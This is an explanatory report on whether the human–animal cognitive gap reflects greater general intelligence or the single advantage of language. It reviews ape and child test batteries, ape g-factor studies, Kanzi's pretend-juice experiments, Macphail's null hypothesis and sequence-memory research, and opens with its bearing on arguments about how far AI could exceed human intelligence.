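# Human and Animal Intelligence: A Large General Difference, or the Single Advantage of Language?

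## What is the disagreement about?

People build computers and send spacecraft to other planets, and no other animal does anything similar. Thinkers have disagreed for centuries about why. Descartes thought that reason set humans apart. In 1871, Darwin wrote that there was no fundamental difference between humans and the higher animals in their mental faculties, according to the entry on uniquely human cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists now have experiments on the question but still disagree.

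The closest living relatives of humans are the chimpanzee and the bonobo. The human line separated from theirs roughly six to eight million years ago, and the human brain is now about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Part of the puzzle is how so large a difference in achievements could arise in such a short evolutionary time.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use the gap between people and animals as evidence about machines. They argue that humans are much more intelligent than other animals, so intelligence can vary over a very wide range, and it would be surprising if humans happened to sit at the top of it. On this view, machines could become far more intelligent than people, and since nothing suggests that progress should slow down near the human level, they could pass it quickly. A popular version of the argument says that AI will stand to humans as humans stand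 to chimpanzees. Vinding (2020) rejects this analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that the step from chimpanzee to modern human was a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated.

### Skalse's argument

Joar Skalse, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, developed a similar doubt step by step in *How Smart Are Humans?* He published the piece on the forum LessWrong on 2 July 2023 under the label "free speculation".

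Skalse first considers the premise that humans are much more intelligent than animals, and he is not convinced of it. As far as he knows, "feral" humans who grew up among animals were not obviously much better than animals at solving problems. The evidence on such cases is poor, but Skalse relies on it only lightly, and he told a reader in the comments that his argument does not depend on it.

Skalse's main argument is that language confounds the comparison between humans and other species. Only humans have complex language, and this difference could explain achievements credited to greater intelligence. Language lets people exchange complicated ideas and build up knowledge over generations, and Skalse thinks this would probably have given humans a very large advantage even if their intelligence were exactly that of other primates. Spaceflight is then weak evidence of superior intelligence,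 because people without language could not have reached space either. In the same discussion, he added that he would not be surprised if orangutans with language but only orangutan intelligence eventually outcompeted humans without language.

From there he proposes that only humans have an inborn ability to use combinatorial language, in which a limited stock of signs combines by rule into unlimited new messages. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds this view too. He also supposes that humans are somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times. Skalse introduces that number with "eg" and "say" to illustrate a modest difference, and he cites no measurement for it. He thinks the hypothesis roughly fits what people have observed, but ends that claim with a question mark.

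If most of the gap between humans and monkeys comes from one discrete difference, language, then another gain of similar size may not be available to AI. Language would be an advantage that a species can gain only once. The result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", meaning AI that is quite a bit more intelligent than people but perhaps not beyond their comprehension.

Skalse claims only that a well-known piece of evidence against a ceiling is unreliable, not that he has found a ceiling. When a reader pressed him, he put the point more technically. If human and animal brains had similar resources but got vastly different results, some methods of thinking would have to be vastly better than others, and methods better than the human one would probably remain to be found. If language explains the results, they no longer support that inference. The human brain's method may then already be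 close to the best available for most tasks, in which case further gains would have to come from more memory, more data and faster hardware. Skalse names one piece of evidence to the contrary, which is that in most board games AI went quickly from below human level to far above it. Some readers accepted all but the last step of his argument, objecting that machines can share knowledge far better than speech allows.

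### Three questions in one

The disagreement mixes three questions. The first is how much better a single human is than a single ape at solving new problems of many kinds, which is what "general intelligence" means in this report. The second is what produced the human advantage. The third is whether a gain of that size could happen again.

Skalse's orangutan example shows how different these are. If somebody gave orangutans language, and after some thousands of years their descendants had farms and cities, that would be strong evidence that language was what the other apes had been missing. But we would learn little about how one human compares with one orangutan on an unfamiliar problem, because the cities would be the work of many generations. We also wouldn't learn whether some further invention could do for animals with language what language had done for animals without it.

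The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees with Skalse about the cause of human superiority but holds a nearly opposite view about what comes next. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) names language as the source of that superiority. Yet Dennett expects the human capacity to comprehend to keep growing, by steps that people today could not understand.

A small difference in individual ability can also produce a large difference in results, even without language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from work on memory limits. An animal has to hold at least four items in mind to recognise the pattern in the sequence ABAB, so an animal that can hold only three will never find it. Apes' complete failure at a task therefore does not show that their minds are far weaker than human minds. Whether a fifth or a fiftieth item would make anything as valuable possible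 is again a separate question.

### Three accounts of the cause

Most of the scientific dispute is about the cause, and the answers fall into three families.

On the capacity account, humans differ from other animals mainly in having more memory, faster learning and more processing in general. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, its clearest recent defenders, argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that genetic changes increased how much information the human brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They think this is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and the rest of what sets humans apart, and they reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit a single special faculty.

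On the language account, the human advantage comes mainly from language, and the difference in general intelligence is modest. The psychologist Euan Macphail had argued in the 1980s that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in general intelligence at all. Two properties of language matter most. The first is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Dennett gives the example of a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, a description that hardly anyone has met before but everyone understands at once. He wonders whether a chimpanzee that knew about men, ropes and dustbins could ever combine them this way. The second property is nesting, or recursion, in which a structure is placed inside another of the same kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example of "It is raining", which can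 go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining".

Dennett's own case is that words let people direct their own thinking over long stretches, look back at their mistakes, and compare notes. Because people compare notes, which chimpanzees never do, human brains are in effect "joined together into a single cognitive system that dwarfs all others". The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos and the researcher Dominic Widdows make a more recent version of the case in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025). They think the greatest human accomplishments require invention, complex inference, a body, self-awareness and language. In their view, many animals meet every requirement except complex language, so human intelligence does not differ in kind from animal intelligence. They argue that the "community of knowledge" made possible by language, and especially writing, set humans apart.

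Pothos and Widdows support this with a survey of things that animals can do, from the hooked tools of New Caledonian crows to the spatial puzzles that dogs solve. Such a survey can show that other species have an ability, but not how much of it they have, which is what we would need to know to call the difference "modest". Dennett is also hard to cite in support of a modest difference, because he thinks that language makes human minds radically different from those of other animals. He agrees with Pothos and Widdows that language causes the difference, but disagrees with them about how much it changes the individual mind.

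On the culture account, the human advantage comes mainly from learning from others and building on what they learned. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, allow that humans may be smarter than other creatures, but argue that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Even the simplest foraging societies depend on a great many tools and on detailed local knowledge that no single member invented. Knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one individual could devise in a lifetime are called cumulative culture. The handbook chapter *Cultural evolution* (2015) counts a species as cultural only if its knowledge and technique have grown beyond what one person could devise in a lifetime, "regardless of how individually intelligent that person is".

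The three accounts overlap. On Skalse's account, language is valuable partly because it carries knowledge from one generation to the next, which is also central to the culture account. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that culture matters, and add that an animal needs fast learning and a large memory to absorb it. The accounts disagree about what had to change first and about what one human could do alone. On the capacity account, a person who grew up with no language and no teachers should still learn much faster than an ape, while on the other two accounts most of the advantage would be gone.

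### Why "far above" needs a scale

Any claim that humans are far more intelligent than apes, or only 1.5 times as intelligent, assumes a scale of intelligence. Several scales are possible, and the gap between humans and apes differs greatly from one to another.

Judged by achievements, the gap between human and animal intelligence is enormous. Chimpanzees have the largest toolkit of any non-human species, around 20 kinds of tool by Cantlon and Piantadosi's count, while humans have built spacecraft. But Skalse thinks this comparison is confounded, because achievements depend on language as well as intelligence.

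Chimpanzees and humans can get similar test scores. In one experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, numerals flashed briefly on a touchscreen, and subjects then had to press their locations in order. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year performed generally within the human range with five numerals. With six, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. The gap here depends on how hard the task is, so neither result measures the true distance between the species.

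Measuring learning speed gives yet another result. In oddity learning, an animal faces three wooden objects on a board and finds food by tipping over the one that differs from the other two. The table shows how many trials each group needed to reach 90% accuracy, based on figures collected by Cantlon and Piantadosi.

| Group | Trials to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
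| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

By this measure, young children learn about eleven times as fast as chimpanzees, and six-year-olds about twenty-three times as fast, while the chimpanzees are less than twice as fast as the monkeys. That looks like a serious problem for the view that the individual difference is modest. However, three-year-olds already talk, and may well have words for "same" and "different" before the test begins. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves partly attribute the human lead in learning such rules to instruction. The comparison therefore has the same confounder that Skalse found in spaceflight.

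No accepted unit converts one of these distances into another. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100, and an ape has no place in the ranking. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that no general measure makes sense for all possible minds, and that people who speak of animal and superhuman intelligence are picturing a rough spectrum. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that species are too specialised for any single definition of intelligence to cover them all. Their own theory does suggest a unit for capacity, bits per second, but most of the comparisons they assemble are in trials, items and percentages.

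Brain volume can at least be measured in cubic centimetres, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. Modern human brains average about 1,250 cubic centimetres, according to *Evolution of human intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 380 cubic centimetres, which would be small for a chimpanzee. Yet it apparently made tools as sophisticated as those of its larger-brained ancestors.

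The disagreement is also about whether to count what humans gain from language and training when comparing their intelligence with animals'. Dennett contrasts "naked animal brains" with the "heavily armed" brains of people who have words, and comparing the two measures the effect of words as well as the brains themselves. One reader of Skalse's post thought this fair. Nobody is born knowing physics, the reader pointed out, but people, unlike animals, can learn it with the right training, and the capacity to profit from training is a large part of what "intelligent" means. If that is right, feral humans are weak evidence about human intelligence, because nobody had trained them. Skalse would ask how much of the capacity to profit from training is simply the capacity for language.

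Even an agreed scale for animal intelligence would not be enough to settle the argument about AI. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a relative scale, on which humans rank high because they are compared with animals, from an absolute one that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. Apes and humans could be far apart on the relative scale and still both be near the bottom of the absolute one, or they could be close together near its top.

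## How do apes and children compare on the same tests?

Psychologists can give apes and people the same tasks and see where the scores differ, even without an agreed scale of intelligence. Early comparisons usually covered only a few skills, and each study used different animals and children of different ages. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) instead gave the same individuals one large set of tasks, called the Primate Cognition Test Battery.

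The battery has 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world and include tracking a hidden object, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a tool. The other six are social and include following someone's gaze and working out what a person is trying to do.

One of the physical tasks, transposition, resembles a shell game. The experimenter puts a reward under one of three cups while the subject watches. She swaps that cup with another, sometimes makes a second swap, then lets the subject choose. A subject who guesses will be right a third of the time.

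In the social-learning task, a human demonstrator opens a tube with food inside by a particular method, such as shaking the food out, and then lets the subject try (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). The subject gets credit only if it uses the demonstrated method.

Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. All were new to the tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses for each domain and some of the tasks.

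| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding food from the noise a cup makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Raking in food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a human's hints to find food | 84 | 63 | 65 |
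| Pointing out the right cup to a human | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They reasoned that if people had better memory, faster learning and stronger inference in general, children should beat apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task. They concluded, in a version of the culture account, that humans have evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these skills to absorb what their group already knows.

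They also acknowledged that humans may instead be set apart by a general understanding of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes on the three tasks that required a judgement about causes before any action, such as finding food by its noise.

### Do the scores rule out a general difference?

The equal physical scores depend heavily on one task, raking in food with a stick. Each subject tried it only once, and chimpanzees did far better than children. Without that task, the published figures give averages of about 73% for children and 68% for chimpanzees. The social average depends just as heavily on copying, which took only three trials but makes up a third of the score. Leaving it out reduces the children's lead over chimpanzees from 38 points to about 20. Children still have a larger advantage on the social tests than on the physical ones,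 but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures.

Guessing also makes differences look smaller than they are. The noise task has two cups, so a subject who understands nothing will still score about 50%. If a subject knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the score minus one. On this simple model, the children knew the answer 70% of the time and the chimpanzees only 22%. The same reasoning increases the chimpanzees' lead in the cup-swapping task, where they would have known the answer about 55% of the time and the children about 35%.

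Herrmann and colleagues warned that the absolute scores meant little because subjects could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones. Luck therefore raised weak performers' scores more on the physical tasks, which would make a gap between apes and children harder to see there.

The results with numerals on a touchscreen also suggest that a general advantage need not be the same size on every task. The test battery is good evidence against a general advantage that is equal on all tasks, but weaker evidence against one that appears only on harder problems.

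The subjects' ages also matter. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, with an average age of 10, while the children were toddlers. Schmitt and colleagues thought it would be "highly desirable" to give the tasks to adult humans, most of whom would presumably find nearly all of them easy. Because the two species grow up at different speeds, equal scores when the children are two and a half don't show how the species compare at other ages.

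Wobber and colleagues studied this development directly by giving an adapted version of the battery to children, chimpanzees and bonobos. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in Wobber's study, cognitive skills developed faster in the children than in the apes, and the children's social skills were more closely related to one another. The faster development makes it unlikely that children and apes would have stayed level for long. It does not show why children develop faster, since they are also learning to talk and being taught by adults.

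The children in the 2007 study had already been using language for about a year, so their success at copying and understanding hints could come from an inborn social talent, a year of conversation, or both. Despite that year of language, they did no better than chimpanzees overall on the physical tasks. This shows that early language is not enough to give a child a large lead on such tasks, but it doesn't show how a child of the same age would score without language.

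Herrmann and colleagues chose this age because they wanted children who had not yet been to school or learned to read. Any age has a drawback, since testing older people would tell us more about mature human intelligence but would also involve more of the language and instruction whose effects we want to separate out.

### Were the apes at a disadvantage?

Humans designed the battery and gave it to the apes, so the children dealt with a member of their own species while the apes did not. The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected to this in a letter about the study. They pointed out that apes had shown social learning when the demonstrator was a familiar ape or a human they had bonded with, and that in some experiments apes had faithfully passed on techniques within and between groups. They urged researchers to test social skills with members of the same species.

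Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their original paper, writing that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no evidence that it mattered whether the other participant was a human or an ape. The apes had also been bolder than the children towards new people and objects, and an ape's boldness did not predict its social scores. Two members of the team, Tomasello and Call (2008), answered similar criticisms by Boesch, arguing that experimenters had controlled for most of these problems. They added that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more.

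The reply is convincing against the idea that the apes were just uncomfortable. They were as good as the children at pointing out the right cup to a human, which would be surprising if dealing with humans had caused the whole gap. The reply is less convincing for copying, where the gap was largest. Haun (2016) notes that the 2007 study placed barriers between the demonstrator and both species, but did not give apes an ape to copy. He thinks the two species might show similarities in social learning if both had the same barriers and a demonstrator of their own species.

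Small changes to a task can also improve apes' results. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reviews several examples. In one, chimpanzees were better at finding hidden food when a human reached for the right container as if competing for it than when the human pointed helpfully. A wrong choice also had worse consequences in the competitive version, so the chimpanzees may simply have paid more attention. Either way, they could do better than their scores on the pointing version suggested.

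### Why did lemurs and ravens do so well?

Schmitt and colleagues later gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons, which are much more distantly related to humans than apes are. They expected apes to do better if larger brains brought higher general intelligence, but the monkeys' results were largely similar to the apes'. Chimpanzees did better than macaques on the spatial and causal tasks, though the causal difference came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques did better than both ape species on the tasks labelled "theory of mind", meaning the understanding of what others see or intend.

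Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the battery to three species of lemur, whose line split from that of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. Their brains range from 1.6 cubic centimetres in the grey mouse lemur to 32 in the ruffed lemur, compared with about 368 in a chimpanzee. The lemurs were generally weaker than apes on spatial tasks, but the seven species of lemurs, monkeys and apes did not differ significantly across the social domain as a whole. When choosing the larger of two amounts of food, mouse lemurs were right 66% of the time, the same as Herrmann's chimpanzees, compared with 71% for the children.

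Pika and colleagues then adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered with their beaks. The ravens scored about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans except on spatial tasks, where they did worse. They reached this level by four months of age and did not improve significantly over the following year.

Much of the similarity between primates and ravens in these results probably comes from the test rather than from very similar minds. Fichtel and colleagues caution against treating lemurs as the equals of apes, and suggest that some of the tasks are not sensitive enough to reveal real differences. Fish and insects have basic number skills like those in the battery, so we may learn little about how primates differ by testing whether they choose the larger pile. Other tasks are so hard for small or clumsy hands that nearly every species fails. For example, no lemur copied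 the demonstrated way of opening the tubes, but lemurs may lack the dexterity to do it.

Different species can also get the same score for different reasons. In the intentions task, a human tries and fails to get at a cup containing food, and the subject then chooses a cup. Ring-tailed lemurs scored 84%, close to the children's 85% and far above the chimpanzees' 59%. It's hard to believe that lemurs understand human intentions as well as children do and much better than chimpanzees do. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the lemurs may have just chosen the cup near the moving hand. If so, the task doesn't measure whether lemurs understand intentions.

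Pika and colleagues describe a study in which four species of parrot scored at chance across the battery, although other experiments have found impressive abilities in parrots. Those parrots worked with many people who had not raised them, while the ravens worked with the two people who had raised them. A low score may therefore reflect an animal's relationship with the experimenter as much as its intelligence.

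If a test barely separates a chimpanzee from an animal with a brain less than a two-hundredth the size, then equal physical scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are not strong evidence that the two are close in general intelligence. The battery also measures only how animals perform when they first meet a task, not how quickly they learn it, which is where children had their large lead in oddity learning.

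The battery still measures something real. Schubiger and colleagues report that chimpanzees' overall performance was fairly stable when researchers retested them on 13 of the tasks two years later. The children's lead in copying is also too large to be noise, even if having a human demonstrator accounts for some of it.

### Do apes have a general factor of intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, often called *g*. Herrmann and colleagues asked whether humans have more general intelligence than apes. Whether apes that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others is a separate question. If not, a single number for an ape's intelligence would leave out much of what matters about its abilities.

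The battery's division into physical and social skills has not held up well either. Pika and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the original chimpanzee and child data that looked at which scores rose and fell together. It found a group of spatial skills but did not support separate physical and social domains.

Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, tested 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans on six tasks at ten points over a year and a half. The tasks included following a human's attention, remembering where food had been and reasoning about quantities. Repeating them let the researchers separate an ape's lasting abilities from its good and bad days. The best predictor of performance was a stable characteristic of the individual ape.

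With data added from other tasks that the same apes had done, most of the nonsocial abilities correlated with each other. An ape that was good at reasoning about quantities tended to be good at other nonsocial tasks too. The social tasks did not correlate with each other or with the nonsocial ones. The apes therefore showed something like a general factor for nonsocial problems, but no single factor covering all the tasks.

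Some of the missing correlations could come from noisy tests, because a task that measures an ability poorly cannot correlate strongly with anything. The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* (2026) reports that the tasks' reliability ranged from very low to acceptable. The researchers judged one task, on reasoning about probabilities, unsuitable for measuring individual differences. In *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody has built tools specifically to assess the different parts of ape cognition.

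Even a clear general factor in apes would not show how far they are below humans. It would show that some apes are consistently better than others, which could be true whether humans were slightly or vastly more intelligent. But the study does show that comparing species by their averages can be misleading. Each species had both strong and weak performers on every task, the two chimpanzee groups differed substantially from each other, and apes that had spent more time in research did better on several tasks.

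The pool of animals is also small. *EVApeCognition*, a dataset published in 2026, combines 150 studies from a research centre in Leipzig, covering 2004 to 2021. Only 81 apes took part, most of them in more than one study, so many findings about apes come from the same few individuals.

### What did Kanzi understand about imaginary juice?

A single animal can sometimes challenge the claim that only humans have a certain ability, such as pretending. Pretending requires keeping an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with the real one, which children do from about the age of two. Bastos and Krupenye, in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), adapted a make-believe tea party to test whether an ape could follow the pretense.

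Kanzi had grown up among humans and communicated with graphic symbols. He also responded to spoken English, so the experimenters could ask him questions. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026) describes the procedure. In training, Kanzi had to point to whichever of two clear bottles contained real juice, and he was right in all 18 trials. Then an experimenter set out two empty transparent cups, pretended to fill both from an empty jug, and pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. She asked him where the juice was. Nobody rewarded him or told him whether he was right during these trials, so he could not learn the answer from feedback.

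Kanzi chose the cup that should still have held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials, or 68%. An ape choosing at random would score that high in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. But he might have believed that the cup really held invisible juice, so the researchers offered him a choice between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. According to *New Study Shows Humans Aren't the Only Species Capable of Imagination* in Tomorrow's World Today, he took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. An experiment with imaginary grapes gave results similar to those of the first experiment.

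These controls make it fairly likely that Kanzi could track a pretend object while knowing it was not there, but it is less clear whether he was pretending. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the 2007 study, told The Independent, for *Do apes have imagination?*, that imagining juice being poured is different from keeping up a pretence that it is real. He would want to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour something. Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, similarly told Live Science that two-year-olds routinely invent pretend actions, such as drinking from empty cups, while this experiment tested only whether Kanzi could follow someone else's.

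Kanzi's upbringing also makes it hard to say what his success means for other apes. If ordinary bonobos can do the same, part of the human capacity for imagination is probably older than language. If Kanzi could do it only because he had learned to use symbols, the result would fit the language account better. Krupenye favours the first possibility and sees the finding as a sign that the ability may go back to the common ancestor of humans and bonobos.

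Kanzi died in March 2025, aged 44. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to study apes without his unusual upbringing. Those apes may be difficult to test, though. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents or objects by a bonobo* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers also began training four other bonobos at Kanzi's facility. Two never began pointing at visible people, and the other two made little progress in pointing at the person shown in a photograph before the research trip ended. An ape that fails the juice test might lack imagination, or it might not understand what the experimenter is asking.

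## Could a larger general capacity explain the difference?

An animal may fail a test because it has misunderstood the task, can't see the objects well or doesn't want the reward. The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that such problems might account for every known difference in intelligence between non-human vertebrates. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he considered three reasons why psychologists had failed to find a convincing difference. They might have missed real differences by blaming too many results on problems such as poor motivation. Each species' way of learning might suit its way of life so closely that nobody could compare species fairly. Or fish, pigeons and apes might be equally intelligent. Macphail preferred the last explanation, which he called the null hypothesis. He suggested that humans might owe their intellectual superiority solely to an inborn device for acquiring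 language.

This is an extreme version of the language account, and it conflicts with the capacity account. If a chimpanzee is no more intelligent than a fish despite its much larger brain, a larger brain is unlikely to have made humans special.

### Do animals differ in intelligence at all?

Macphail's case depended on "contextual variables", features of a test that affect an animal's performance but have nothing to do with its intelligence. The term came from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who was discussing fish that had done badly at a learning task. As Colombo and Scarf recount in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), Bitterman pointed out that the task might have demanded too much of the fish's senses or movements, or that the fish might not have been hungry enough. Macphail held that researchers must rule out differences in perception, movement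 and motivation before concluding that one species is more intelligent than another.

In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and gets food for choosing the same picture from two options. The experimenter then switches to new pictures to test whether the animal has learned a general idea of sameness. Chimpanzees match new pictures almost at once, but pigeons in many early experiments did not. Researchers later found that a pigeon's success depended on how many times it had to peck the sample before the options appeared. Pigeons that had to peck it ten or twenty times could match new pictures, while those that pecked once or not at all could not.

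Another group of pigeons then failed even with twenty pecks, because they had trained with only two pictures. Two pictures make only four displays (two samples, one wrong option for each, and two sides for the right answer), so a bird can memorise which side to peck for each. Three pictures make twelve displays, and pigeons that trained with three pictures and twenty pecks did as well with new pictures as monkeys had.

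Monkeys, however, had needed only two pictures and a single response. Colombo and Scarf conclude that animals differ in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the task for them to succeed, but not in kind.

The rule also has a serious weakness. Macphail admitted that there is no finite list of contextual variables, so a researcher can never be sure of excluding them all. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, thinks this may make the null hypothesis impossible to disprove.

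Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, offer a way around this problem. They reason that if contextual variables caused all the differences, results should differ most between distantly related species, whose senses and habits are least alike. Yet apes, parrots and crows can track an object that someone moves around inside a container, while lemurs and ring doves cannot. Lemurs succeed when they can see the object move, so they do not seem to have a general problem with the task. The pattern is hard to explain unless some species are better than others at this kind of reasoning.

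Both papers belong to a collection that reassessed Macphail's claims, and Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) summarise it in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that animals do not differ from one another in kind, but most thought that they differ in degree. Michael Corballis, one of the few who also discussed Macphail's claim about language, argued that language draws on several abilities, such as understanding other minds, that other animals have to varying degrees. If animals differ from one another in degree, the difference between apes and humans could also be one of degree.

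### What does the capacity account predict?

Cantlon and Piantadosi think a larger general capacity does explain the difference. They argue that theories based on one special faculty fail for two reasons. Language, mathematics and toolmaking are so different that a special faculty for one would not explain the others. And a special faculty for, say, grammar would not explain why humans are better than apes at remembering pictures.

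Researchers who attribute the difference to a larger general capacity draw three predictions from their theory. Other animals should have some success at everything people have considered uniquely human. Humans should do better than other animals even at simple learning and memory tasks. And a small increase in capacity should sometimes make an entirely new ability possible.

The first prediction has held up fairly well. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only the children, aged three to four, also learned the third. Animals can even compare one relation with another, as in the analogy "dog is to doghouse as bird is to birdhouse". Chimpanzees do this more easily if they have learned symbols for "same" and "different", and crows can solve simple versions without symbols.

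But such partial success does little to show which account is right, because Skalse also thinks apes are fairly intelligent and would expect them to solve part of a puzzle box. The second prediction is a better test, because the language account gives less reason to expect a large human lead in tasks that do not involve words.

### How much faster do people learn and remember?

In the odd-one-out task with wooden objects, young children learned many times faster than chimpanzees, while cats and raccoons were still choosing at random after 4,800 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a special faculty for language or social life is unlikely to explain these differences, because the objects are arbitrary and the rule could apply to anything.

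The number of trials also depends heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe another odd-one-out problem that apes learned in 530 to 640 trials and monkeys in 940 to 2,060. The apes still learned faster than the monkeys, but they needed only about a quarter of the 2,208 trials chimpanzees had needed with the wooden objects. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, repeats the general warning that such comparisons mix intellectual with non-intellectual abilities. A bored or distracted animal will need more trials, however intelligent it is.

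Memory tasks show large differences too. The table combines results that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected with others from *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017). In the tapping task, locations light up one after another and the subject has to touch them in the same order.

| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to recognise pictures | More than 2,500 in about five hours | Pigeons: 1,000 in 700 sessions; baboons: 3,500–5,000 in three to five years |
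| Repeating a sequence of taps | Above chance with up to six locations | Baboons: consistently above chance only with three or four |
| Finding matching pairs of cards | Can keep track of 12 cards | Chimpanzees and macaques: fewer than 4 |
| Telling tone sequences apart | 90% correct after 30 trials per sequence | Macaques: 70% correct after 400 |
| Telling the light sequence AB from AA, BA and BB | Over 95% correct within 25 trials per sequence | Pigeons: 85% correct after 1,000 |

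Memories also last longer in humans. In a test of memory for lists, pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as people's.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite an estimate that people can remember 50 times as many pictures as baboons. This compares an estimate of how many pictures people could remember, more than 200,000, with the number that baboons actually learned, so the true ratio could be quite different.

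### Is it capacity, or memory for order?

The results on sequence learning fit the capacity account less well than they first appear to. Ghirlanda and colleagues combined 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found no significant difference among them in how fast they learned. If sequence learning depended on general capacity, monkeys should do better than pigeons. Instead, nonhuman animals all seem about equally bad at it, and humans are far better.

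Their explanation is that animals do not store the order of events. Each stimulus leaves a trace in memory that grows while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards, and the animal has only the strengths of these traces to go on. Suppose, for illustration, that a stimulus brings its own trace 80% of the way to a maximum of 1, and that a trace halves while a different stimulus is present. The four sequences then leave these traces:

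| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The closer two sequences are in this table, the harder they should be to tell apart. An animal should therefore confuse AB with BB most often and with AA least often, and experiments have found this pattern. With rates fitted to the data, the model predicted animals' scores in 68 datasets with an average error of 5.9%. A learner that stored "first A, then B" would find all the comparisons much easier, as people do. Ghirlanda and colleagues conclude that better coding of order may be a key difference between humans and other animals. That would be a more specific advantage than general capacity, although it would help with language, planning and tool use.

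The 108 experiments included no great apes. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) reports a later experiment in which bonobos did not remember sequences with any precision. The five people who did the same task learned it in about 22 trials on average.

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, object that all these sequences were arbitrary. People are used to sequences of symbols and quickly guess that the order matters, but an animal has no reason to. They therefore designed a task in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter put two things, such as a paper towel and a reward, into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the reward stayed inside. If the reward went in first, it fell through into a box where the subject could not get it. The subject then chose between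 the tube and a smaller but certain reward. In a second version, the same order predicted a reward in a separate box, with no physical reason for the connection.

People did much better with the physical connection. Children aged 3 to 11 were right 78% of the time with it and 52% without it, which is hardly better than guessing. Without it, their scores did not improve between the ages of 3 and 10. Adults scored 81% with it and 69% without it.

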